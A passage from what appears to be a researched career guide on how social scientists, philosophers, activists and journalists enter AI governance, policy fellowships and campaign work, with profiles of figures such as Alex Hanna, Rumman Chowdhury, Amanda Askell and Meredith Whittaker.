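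Hanna's letter uses sociology to analyse Google. She draws on research about "racialized organizations" to argue that apparently neutral practices, such as performance reviews, can favour white employees. She also uses the scholar Sara Ahmed's idea that people who complain learn how an institution really works. The head of Google Research had said that a wide range of experts, including social scientists, helped review papers. Hanna, who described herself as "one of only a handful of social scientists on staff," called this false.

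The day after leaving Google, Hanna became director of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, where she still works. In 2025 she and the linguist Emily Bender published *The AI Con*, a book disputing the industry's claims about its products.

### Rumman Chowdhury

Rumman Chowdhury's training was also more quantitative than "political scientist" might suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Rumman Chowdhury* lists two undergraduate degrees from MIT and a master's in quantitative methods from Columbia. Chowdhury completed a doctorate in political science at UC San Diego in 2017. Chowdhury's website describes early jobs at the Council of State Governments, which supports US state officials, and in market forecasting at a consulting firm.

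Chowdhury worked at Metis, which taught data science. In The M Dash's *California's Coolest Data Scientist*, she said that at Metis she had been able to shape how people understood the field, and that she chose jobs largely by who her boss would be. She then joined Accenture, a large consulting company, in 2017 to build a responsible AI practice, and developed a tool for detecting and reducing bias in clients' models. Afterward, she founded Parity, which audited algorithms.

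In 2021 Chowdhury moved to Twitter to direct its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency, and Accountability team, which combined researchers and engineers. The team ran what her website calls the first AI bias bounty, paying outsiders who found biases in the software that cropped users' pictures. Chowdhury and a colleague also published findings that Twitter's timeline amplified the political right more than the left in six of seven countries. Twitter closed the team soon after Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. In *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside*, Chowdhury (2023) blamed unchecked power in technology companies for the harm that followed.

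By then Chowdhury was building Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems and offers prizes for finding bias. She also became the US State Department's first science envoy for AI. According to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*, she stepped down as the nonprofit's chief executive in 2025 and formed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The company is also called Humane Intelligence.

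Chowdhury told UC San Diego Magazine (*UC San Diego Alumna Evaluates Ethics in AI Algorithms*, 2024) that her political science doctorate taught her, in addition to statistics, to examine how institutions create imbalances of power by accumulating technology, water or other resources. Bias bounties fit that interest because they let people outside a company test a system that otherwise only the company's staff could test.

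### Amanda Askell

Both of Amanda Askell's postgraduate degrees are in philosophy, from Oxford and New York University. Her doctoral thesis was on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes when the number of people is infinite. If a universe contains infinitely many happy people, making one more person happy doesn't increase total happiness, although it seems like an improvement.

Amanda Askell joined OpenAI's policy team in November 2018, soon after finishing her doctorate. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*, her work there covered responsible development, cooperation and "safety via debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to help a person judge a question that is hard to check alone. In a 2019 talk she asked whether competition could make companies cut corners on safety. Such competition is a collective action problem, because each company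 has a reason to hurry even if all would be better off going slowly.

Askell moved to Anthropic in March 2021. The online biography *Amanda Askell* attributes the move to concern that OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority. She told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that she had started in policy and later tried technical work to see whether she could do it. By the end of 2021 she was the first author of *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a technical paper on making language models helpful, honest and harmless.

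Askell now leads Anthropic's personality alignment team and is the primary author of Claude's constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words on the model's values and character, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, partly by having Claude models write example conversations that fit it and rank possible answers by how well they follow it. A vague sentence in it can therefore affect how a model answers a very large number of people.

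Askell's philosophical training shows in how the constitution handles rules. A fixed rule is predictable but can give a bad result in a case its author didn't foresee. Askell and her co-authors mostly explain their reasons so that the model can apply them to new cases, but they keep a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons.

Askell took an early interest in how people treat moral convictions they don't share. In an interview with 80,000 Hours soon after her doctorate, she discussed a family who treat a niece's refusal to eat meat as fussiness, though they would respect a religious objection. The same family might dismiss an uncle who opposes abortion without considering that he sincerely believes it is murder. Anyone writing rules for a chatbot has to think about how to treat such convictions, because its users hold moral views that its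 developers don't share.

Askell's career is a poor guide to other people's chances of entering the field. Very few people write these documents, and she joined OpenAI when it was still a small nonprofit and far fewer people wanted to work there.

### Whether to learn programming

Career advisers often tell social scientists and philosophers to learn some programming or machine learning. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* lists programming, comfort with numbers and the ability to follow a machine-learning paper among the skills needed for almost any technical governance job. It also says that people with substantial skills in other areas can do some of these jobs with much less technical depth. However, its examples of "fairly modest" credentials are still technical degrees, a bachelor's in computer science and a master's in machine learning.

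80,000 Hours supports its advice with the example of US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the government restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to put it just below the threshold. A political scientist might have predicted that Nvidia would look for a way around the rule, but finding the weak specification in advance required someone who understood the hardware or at least knew which engineer to ask.

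For research jobs, the hiring evidence mostly supports the advice. Rismani and Moon found that employers asked for basic programming even in jobs for philosophers and social scientists. Hanna and Chowdhury both had strong quantitative training before they entered technology companies, and Askell took up technical work later. Ohio State's *Alumna Profile* describes a less famous political scientist who wrote software packages in the statistical language R during her doctorate, then worked in data science and measurement in the technology industry.

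The case for technical skills is weaker in management and policy jobs. Most of the managers in Rismani and Moon's interviews had non-technical degrees, and the one policy analyst was a lawyer with a master's in technology law. Hanna's advice to doctoral students focuses on other skills. She recommends presenting a thesis as evidence of project management, and says that running a research project with almost 20 people prepared her for work at Google. She also values being able to explain sociological ideas in terms engineers can use. Hanna could already program, so she may underrate how much that helped.

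None of this evidence compares similar applicants with and without programming skills, so it can't show how much difference a programming course makes. Job advertisements also tend to describe an ideal candidate whom the employer doesn't expect to find. Some researchers think employers ask for the wrong thing. Rismani and Moon cite Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, who criticise the search for "ethics unicorns", programmers expected to solve social problems as well.

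A reasonable target for someone who wants a research job is to be able to analyse a dataset in Python or R and follow a paper that evaluates a model. A second degree in computer science is much harder to justify. AI models can now write most routine analysis code from a plain description, so learning statistics is probably more useful than practising programming, because the researcher still has to notice when code runs without errors but performs the wrong analysis for the question.

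## How activists, organisers and journalists enter

Campaign groups mostly hire people who have campaigned before, and many will teach new employees about AI. Beginners tend to start by volunteering, founding a student group, or organising colleagues where they already work.

### Volunteering for a group, or founding one

About 200 people a month apply to volunteer for PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to halt development of the most capable AI systems. In Germany, an experienced volunteer helps a newcomer plan a first event, travels to the newcomer's city to hand out flyers, and then adds the new group to a monthly call. In 2025 PauseAI US, a separate organisation, looked for unpaid local leaders who knew about AI governance and could give 5 to 10 hours a week.

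Friends matter a great deal in recruitment. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went and those who withdrew believed in the cause about equally, but those who went had more friends taking part and more experience of activism. Going to a local meeting is therefore probably a better start than writing to an organisation's head office.

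Few volunteers go on to paid jobs. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had worked in deep learning for about ten years, and then worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay. PauseAI's *Organizing Director* (2025) offered €40,000 to €60,000, and in summer 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a part-time job supporting PauseAI's local groups in Britain at $38,100. PauseAI's *Community Manager Vacancy*, also for a part-time job, closed early because so many people applied.

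These jobs are also insecure. In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It needed about $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and about $1 million to expand as planned. Anyone considering a job at a group this small should ask how many months of salaries it can already pay.

Some campaigners start their own groups. Joy Buolamwini started the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 as a graduate student at MIT, after face-detection software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The league publishes research on biased systems, collects accounts from people those systems have harmed, and campaigns through art and film. Foundations pay for much of this work. Buolamwini is a computer scientist, and her research on face recognition won the group much of its early attention, so a founder without that training needs another way to get noticed.

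### Sneha Revanur

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in July 2020 while she was in high school. The group's first campaign opposed Proposition 25, a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with computer-assisted estimates of whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. Students did the work as volunteers.

Global Indian's *Meet Sneha Revanur, the Gen Z activist championing AI governance* (2023) described her as an 18-year-old student at Williams College and her organisation as the world's largest youth activist group on AI. At Stanford, she then studied symbolic systems, which combines computing with philosophy, linguistics and psychology. Encode's *Sneha Revanur* also mentions a summer fellowship at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group.

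Encode became a professional organisation. Its *Our Team* page listed Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen as vice presidents in December 2024, and both are now co-executive directors in Washington. Revanur is still president. It isn't clear when she started being paid a salary. She was in school or college for at least the first three years, which probably made unpaid campaigning easier to afford.

### Organising at work

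An employee can begin campaigning without changing jobs. Most of the work is talking to colleagues one at a time, finding out what bothers them, and agreeing on a demand that enough of them will support. The organiser usually does this unpaid, on top of an ordinary job. Employees of Google's parent company launched the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021 and set dues at 1% of a member's pay. The union belongs to the Communications Workers of America, which is large enough to employ organisers.

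Volunteers sometimes move into those staff jobs. Emma Kinema co-founded Game Workers Unite, a network of people in the video game industry, and in 2020 the Communications Workers hired her for its new campaign to organise technology employees. A staff organiser coaches employees through the same conversations at many workplaces. Other union staff research how employers use AI, or negotiate contract clauses on when employers may use it to monitor or replace people.

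### Meredith Whittaker

Meredith Whittaker studied rhetoric and English literature at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined Google in 2006 in customer support. She later helped set up Measurement Lab, which collects public data on the performance of internet connections, and founded a group at Google that worked with outside researchers. She moved into technology policy through this work and learned the technical side on the job.

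In 2017 Whittaker and the researcher Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study AI's effects on society. Whittaker kept her Google job while helping to run the institute, so Google was paying her during her first years as a public critic. She left Google in July 2019, after helping to organise employee protests there. She had said that Google told her to give up her work at AI Now, and Google denied retaliating against her.

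Whittaker then worked at the university full time. In November 2021 Lina Khan appointed her as a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which Khan chaired. In September 2022 Whittaker became president of Signal, a nonprofit that runs an encrypted messaging app and depends largely on donations.

Someone starting now would struggle to repeat Whittaker's career. She spent 13 years at Google, and joined when a literature graduate in a support job could still start a research group there. Her moves after Google depended less on that early luck, because by then she had an institute, published research and a public reputation.

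### Who campaign groups hired in 2026

AI became an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections, and new groups formed to influence them. Many of their leaders came from other causes or from government:

- Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January to build grassroots support for AI safeguards before the 2028 presidential election. In August Jon Warnow took over as executive director. He had co-founded the climate group 350.org and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns.
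- The Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee, in June. It had about $5 million from technology employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web (2026).
- Alex Roark, an official at the Federal Communications Commission under President Biden, founded the American Innovation Policy Forum. As Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported, its fellows were to brief lawmakers from the autumn.
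- Parents, technologists and conservative policy figures started another group, according to Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026).

Existing groups also grew. In a June advertisement, *Senior Operations Manager*, Encode said it planned to grow from 7 staff to as many as 20 within 18 months. By July it listed ten people. Seve Christian, who directs its California policy, has degrees in comparative religion and in multicultural and gender studies, and worked for seven years in the state legislature. Jesse Rothman, who manages coalitions, has a master's from Harvard Divinity School and previously ran an AI task force at a criminal justice organisation. The operations associate studied philosophy and English and had managed operations at a tree nonprofit. Two of the ten are lawyers who had also worked in the federal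 government.

The jobs resemble campaign work on any other subject. *Organizing Director* describes a post at a group that had not yet launched. The director would recruit volunteers, train them to host house parties and then to run local teams, and arrange demonstrations and lobbying days. At Humans in Control, paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams. ControlAI's *Policy Advisor* describes a job that involves briefing members of Congress, as part of a campaign to prohibit what the group calls runaway machine intelligence.

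American groups can pay far more than PauseAI, at least for experienced people. ControlAI's figures come from its *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor*, which notes that most people start in the lower half of the range.

| Job | Employer | Salary | What the employer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advisor | ControlAI | $90,000–$160,000 | Military or national security experience a strong plus; technical AI safety experience not sought |
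| Senior operations manager | Encode | $130,000–$160,000 | About five years in operations, finance or similar work |
| *Organizing Director* | New US campaign group | $150,000–$175,000 | At least ten years of organising; willingness to learn about AI policy |
| Federal affairs role | Encode | $175,000–$210,000 | Background in policy, law or similar; knowledge of AI preferred |

Some employers do expect AI knowledge. Protect Democracy asks for significant expertise in AI policy or online platforms, as well as advocacy experience, for its *Tech Policy Strategist, AI for Democracy Action Lab* role. Humans in Control required in-person organising experience, which is harder to learn from a course, for its *Grassroots Engagement Director* role.

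Some people can move into AI work without changing employers. The AI Now Institute has brought labour, climate, immigration and child safety groups into a coalition on AI policy. A union researcher or children's campaigner in one of those groups may be able to work on AI issues in their existing job, and later use that experience to apply elsewhere.

It's hard to know how many of the new jobs will last. Political committees raise much of their money for a particular election, and donors may lose interest once it is over. But some groups are already planning for 2028, and Humans in Control is asking donors for multi-year commitments. Vacancies can be scarce even in a growing field. Irreplaceable, which is building a movement for federal AI laws, had none in August 2026, though it invited people to send résumés.

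### Journalism fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays people to report on AI inside established newsrooms. Fellows in the 2027–28 round spend the summer in full-time remote training and at a week-long meeting, then work as reporters for nine months, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. A placement can continue for another year, but neither the extension nor a permanent job is guaranteed.

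Applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and newsrooms. The process runs from the November deadline to late March. Most fellows need to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, because the program rarely sponsors visas.

Pay for Tarbell Center fellows has risen quickly. The center offered up to $50,000 in 2025. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* lists a range of $60,000 to $80,000, and the range for 2027–28 is $75,000 to $120,000. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, can earn up to $135,000. The 2026 round did not require experience in journalism, but competition was probably severe. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an employee describes vetting more than 2,000 fellowship applications as part of the job.

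Other fellowships suit people who already report for a living. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduced nine journalists from five continents, several of them freelancers. Each gets up to $25,000 over ten months, plus training and mentoring, to investigate subjects such as surveillance and governments' use of AI. That would be a low salary in New York, but it is useful to a reporter with other income.

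A fellowship can lead to a permanent post. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, held fellowships at WIRED and Vox before becoming a reporter at Transformer, the AI news outlet. The Tarbell Center plans to distribute at least $10 million to newsrooms and other media projects by the end of 2027, which may create more newsroom jobs (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The grants can pay for new reporting teams, but a newsroom would need other money to keep a team after its grant ends.

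A journalism fellow can expect companies that dislike an article to bring up who funds the fellow's salary, even if the funder does not direct coverage. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained to NBC News about a Tarbell fellow's article on the company's legal threats against nonprofits. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure to the article. Newsroom staff told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows, and Tarbell said it never directs coverage.

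### Whether an activist record closes doors

The evidence on how an activist past affects hiring comes mostly from individual careers, and it includes no comparison of similar applicants with and without such a past. Rejected applicants also rarely learn the real reason.

Several prominent critics have worked in government. Besides Whittaker, the FTC hired Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West from AI Now in 2021. Rashida Richardson, who also has a record of criticising AI systems, went from the New York Civil Liberties Union to AI Now and then to the White House science office. She later became a senior counsel at Mastercard working on AI and privacy, although Mastercard isn't an AI developer.

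These examples come from a period when some officials were sympathetic to such applicants. Khan was herself a well-known critic of large technology companies, and an official with other views could hold the same record against an applicant. The risk is especially high for political appointments. For career civil service posts, US law forbids managers from choosing people by party affiliation. An arrest at a protest is a more concrete problem than campaign membership, because investigators ask about arrests when someone applies for a security clearance.

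People can face opposition because of their associations even if they aren't activists. Some staff at the US standards agency objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano because of his ties to effective altruism, according to a March 2024 report by the news site VentureBeat, but the government appointed him anyway.

There is no well-established case of a frontier AI company rejecting an applicant over past campaigning, but such a decision would seldom leave public evidence. Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins at its offices over a contract with the Israeli government. An employer may react more harshly to a protest in its own building than to a petition an applicant signed years earlier.

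Journalism conflicts most clearly with advocacy, because many newsrooms forbid reporters to campaign on subjects they cover. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell center says it does not select its media fellows for "ideological alignment". A Tarbell employee advised people who thrive as vocal advocates and find neutrality frustrating not to join the center's own staff.

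What a person campaigned for probably matters as much as the fact that they campaigned. Someone who exposed bias in a hiring tool can offer to help a company fix its own hiring tool, but someone who has demanded that a company stop building its main product will have to explain why they want to work there, and the company may not believe them.

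## Policy fellowships and the evidence on how careers develop

A policy fellowship gives a government office or think tank an extra temporary staff member, usually at no salary cost, and gives the fellow a first job in policy.

The best-known American programme for AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship, which began in 2022. Its co-founder, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot, had previously recruited staff for a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot wanted to help the technical people, but his account is encouraging for lawyers and social scientists who already know how policy works.

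### From application to placement

Applicants to Horizon answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. Applications for the 2027 round closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

From January to March, fellows train remotely while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy. In April and May they approach the host organisations they prefer, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Past hosts include the Department of Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fellows typically start their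 placements in the summer, almost a year after applying. Horizon pays them, and the host decides what they work on.

An offer from Horizon is therefore not yet a job, although Horizon says nearly all its fellows find a host. The terms depend on experience:

| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
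| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |

According to the job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026), more than 80 fellows had taken up placements since 2022, and another 35 were joining in 2026. Horizon's *Program Director (Talent)*, an advertisement from the same winter, mentions "well over 1,000 applications" in the latest round. If there had been exactly 1,000 applications for 35 places, the acceptance rate would be 3.5%, so the true rate is lower. With 1,500 applications, it would be 2.3%. Applicants can learn little about their own chances from these rates, because Horizon doesn't say how many of the other applicants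 were plausible candidates.

People who can't leave their jobs can try Horizon's Career Accelerator, a nine-month, part-time programme of mentoring, online training and introductions to hiring managers. It has no minimum requirements for education or work experience. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises grants of up to $100,000 per participant, for costs such as an unpaid internship or a move to Washington. Horizon committed about $400,000 to its first 60 or so participants, an average of less than $7,000 each, so very few of them can have received the maximum.

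### Other fellowships and courses

TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2015, when only seven of about 3,500 congressional staff had formal technical training. Its rules, listed in *Application & Fellowship Resources*, are stricter than Horizon's. Applicants generally need US citizenship and either at least two years of full-time work or a recent master's degree or doctorate. They also need to understand how technology is built or how technology policy works in practice. Applicants remove their names from their résumés so the first reviewers don't know who they are.

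Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress has widened its definition of a technologist to include journalists, economists and people with legal experience. The change is hard to see among the 15 fellows who started in 2026. In TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, two list political science degrees and none lists a law degree, though some of the biographies don't mention degrees. Those two had already worked in technology, Elizabeth Merrigan as the lead for teen content safety on the Facebook app and Jeremy Yu as a technology consultant.

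The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a fellowship that is closer to a short research post. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes a three-month programme in which fellows carry out a research project of their choice with an expert's guidance. The programme takes both beginners and professionals from neighbouring fields. Fellows leave with a piece of research and some contacts, but without experience of working in a government office.

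In Europe, the Talos Fellowship combines part-time online training with a week of meetings in Brussels and, for some fellows, a paid placement of several months, usually at a think tank. Graduates can also apply for the European Commission's five-month traineeships, which accept people from any discipline.

BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs online courses on AI governance and safety. Anyone can read the materials for free, and those admitted discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. A course lets people find out whether the subject interests them, but it comes with no salary or placement, and a certificate is much weaker evidence of ability than a year in a Senate office.

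Of these programmes, only TechCongress has reliable figures on how many participants come from law or social science. Horizon says its fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors, but doesn't say how many.

### The dispute over who pays

Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, launched the programme that became the Horizon Fellowship and put $2,869,940 into its 2022 cohort. In October 2023 Politico reported that more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, and a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel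 Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay these fellows' salaries.

Some critics applied the distraction argument to the fellows, fearing that they would distract Congress from rules that would restrict companies now. Others object to the placements regardless of what the fellows believe. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place people in Congress who may write laws about AI (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

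Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, so "the AI industry" in Stretton's description isn't quite accurate for it. Horizon's connection to the industry is less direct. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and some Horizon fellows used to work at AI companies. Stretton's description better fits the six congressional AI fellows whom Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to fund through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

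Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen fellows for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Fellows have worked in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count. Some have published essays against the idea that AI will cause an apocalypse.

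This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to do, and there is little evidence for that charge. The Washington Examiner's main example is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it, and many national security hawks favour such controls for their own reasons.

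But donors can influence Congress without giving instructions. By paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology but not in labour law or policing, they affect which subjects an office has time for. Horizon's policy on donors doesn't prevent this, because the programme exists to supply expertise on chosen subjects.

It is also hard to identify all of Horizon's donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About 39% came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are Open Philanthropy's main funders. Another 58% came through three charities that pass on money for donors they don't have to name. TechCongress has a stronger claim to independence, since it refuses corporate money and says no single funder provides more than 20% of its budget.

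Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts. Until the 1990s it had the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed. A replacement might now cost about $100 million a year, according to an estimate in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly positive but asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. Zwetsloot also thinks that government needs permanent in-house expertise and that fellowships are too small to provide it.

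Applicants now have a practical reason to care about this dispute. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Trump administration officials spent part of September 2026 attacking effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Two months earlier, Horizon had listed the department as an employer of its alumni. Horizon fellows can evidently get hired there, but they may want to prepare for questions about the programme's donors.

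### What the alumni figures count

Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. This figure counts everyone who took such a job after the fellowship, including any who have since left, so it isn't a retention rate. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier review for donors by Founders Pledge, makes the stronger claim that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the programme got worse, because a perfect record is much more likely in a small first group than in a larger one.

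The result also depends on what counts as policy. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other civil society organisations, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs, so by a broad definition nearly all of them stay in policy. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that only 35 of 130 fellows, or 27%, became full-time congressional staff. When the Knight Foundation paid for an expansion, TechCongress hoped a third of its fellows would do so, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. The 2025 cohort met that goal, with five of 14.

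The split into thirds is also some of the better evidence on how people move between sectors, although it covers only technologists. People move from companies into government too. At least five of the 15 fellows in 2026 had worked at LinkedIn, Meta, Intel, Google or GitHub. One of them, Yalini Prabhakaran, led responsible AI at GitHub and now works on AI, surveillance and competition law for the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Joel Burke, an earlier fellow, went from an AI start-up to Congress and then to a policy job at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. These cases show that a company job needn't rule out a later one in government, but not how many people tried the same move and failed.

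How long it takes to get a first permanent job is even harder to establish. Someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 would start work in summer 2027 and finish a first 12-month term in summer 2028, so a permanent job might come about two years after the application. One Career Accelerator participant said the programme helped launch a policy career "within months", but Horizon chose that testimonial for an advertisement. The median time for everyone who started, including those who gave up, would be a useful figure.

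### Whether a fellowship causes a career

Even if 90% of fellows stayed in policy for a decade, that would not show the fellowship was the reason. Horizon chooses a few dozen people from more than a thousand and looks for those who already want this career. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon has to select people who will accept public-sector pay in the long run, and that a very high stipend would attract the wrong applicants. This is a sensible way to run a fellowship, but it means many fellows would probably have found policy jobs anyway.

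The evidence doesn't show what happened to similar people whom Horizon rejected. Suppose 90% of fellows are working in policy three years later. If 30% of equally strong rejected applicants are too, the fellowship may have added 60 percentage points, but if 80% are, it may have added only 10.

Asking the fellows doesn't solve this. Founders Pledge reports that fellows said the programme had affected their decision to enter public service, and that all of them planned to continue. But people can't easily know what they would have done otherwise, and they may feel grateful to an organisation that paid them and found them a job. Horizon also has an interest in the answer, because a high success rate helps it raise money.

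The cleanest test would be a lottery. Horizon could, for example, identify 70 applicants it considered about equally good, offer places to 35 at random, and follow both groups for five years. If it didn't want to leave places to chance, it could compare the people just above its cutoff with those just below. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2015), the economists Will Dobbie and Roland Fryer made this second comparison for Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor schools. They surveyed former applicants and found that taking part made people more likely to work in education later.

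Horizon already scores applicants, so it could probably run a similar study. With only 35 places a year, it would need to combine several rounds to get enough applicants near the cutoff. It should also check applicants' later jobs through public profiles and staff lists, because people who have left policy may be less likely to answer a survey from a policy fellowship.

Until someone does this, the Teach For America result is a reason to think such programmes can change careers, though teaching is very different from policy work. A policy fellowship probably has the largest effect on people with no contacts in Washington, because they lack experience and introductions, and a smaller effect on someone like a former congressional intern with a Georgetown law degree.

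### Competition for junior posts

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says total applications to its programmes more than tripled in a year. Part of the increase may come from programmes it has added, and AI has made applications quicker to write. Khan says reviewers at TechCongress notice when applicants use a language model to answer personal questions or write large parts of their essays. Still, a thousand applications for 35 places suggest that beginners face severe competition, as do the 2,000 applications that one Tarbell employee reviewed for journalism fellowships.

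Horizon also says that government badly lacks people who understand AI. Both can be true if the shortage is of experienced specialists. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon advertised a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship in July 2026, which places experienced professionals in the executive branch as soon as possible to work on AI security. A shortage at that level may not help entry-level applicants.

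Recruiters' statements may also overstate demand. Horizon reports that most fellows receive several offers, but the host doesn't pay the salary, and an office that gladly takes a free fellow may have no money to employ one. Conversions to paid staff are better evidence of demand, and TechCongress's 27% is far below a placement rate near 100%. Pay may also discourage fellows from staying, since a Horizon fellow on $130,000 could face a large cut on joining a congressional office, where some junior salaries are less than half that.

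Ordinary routes into the US government have also narrowed. In 2025 the Trump administration froze most civilian hiring, cut the federal workforce by roughly a tenth, and abolished the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into federal agencies since the 1970s. Some of the experienced officials who lost their jobs are probably competing with beginners for posts at think tanks and nonprofits.

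### Whether AI is replacing junior research and drafting

Junior policy staff spend much of their time summarising bills, collecting background for memos and drafting letters. Current AI models can produce a usable first version of this work in minutes, and congressional offices have started to use them. The House of Representatives began giving thousands of staff access to Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. Evan Straka, a TechCongress fellow with Senator Mark Warner, is helping to develop AI tools for staff to research, track and process information, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

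It is less clear whether this has reduced the number of junior jobs. The strongest evidence that AI is hurting young workers in general comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

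Technology companies were also cutting back around this time after a pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same company, and the difference remained. But their clearest examples were software developers and customer service staff, whose work is quite different from a legislative aide's.

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab were more sceptical in October 2025. They found that the mix of occupations in the US was not changing much faster than it had during earlier technological shifts, such as the spread of the internet. They studied the whole workforce, so they could easily have missed a fall in employment among young people in a few occupations.

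Law is a useful comparison because junior lawyers do so much research and drafting. According to the National Association for Law Placement, more than 93% of American law graduates from the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. But that count dates from March 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

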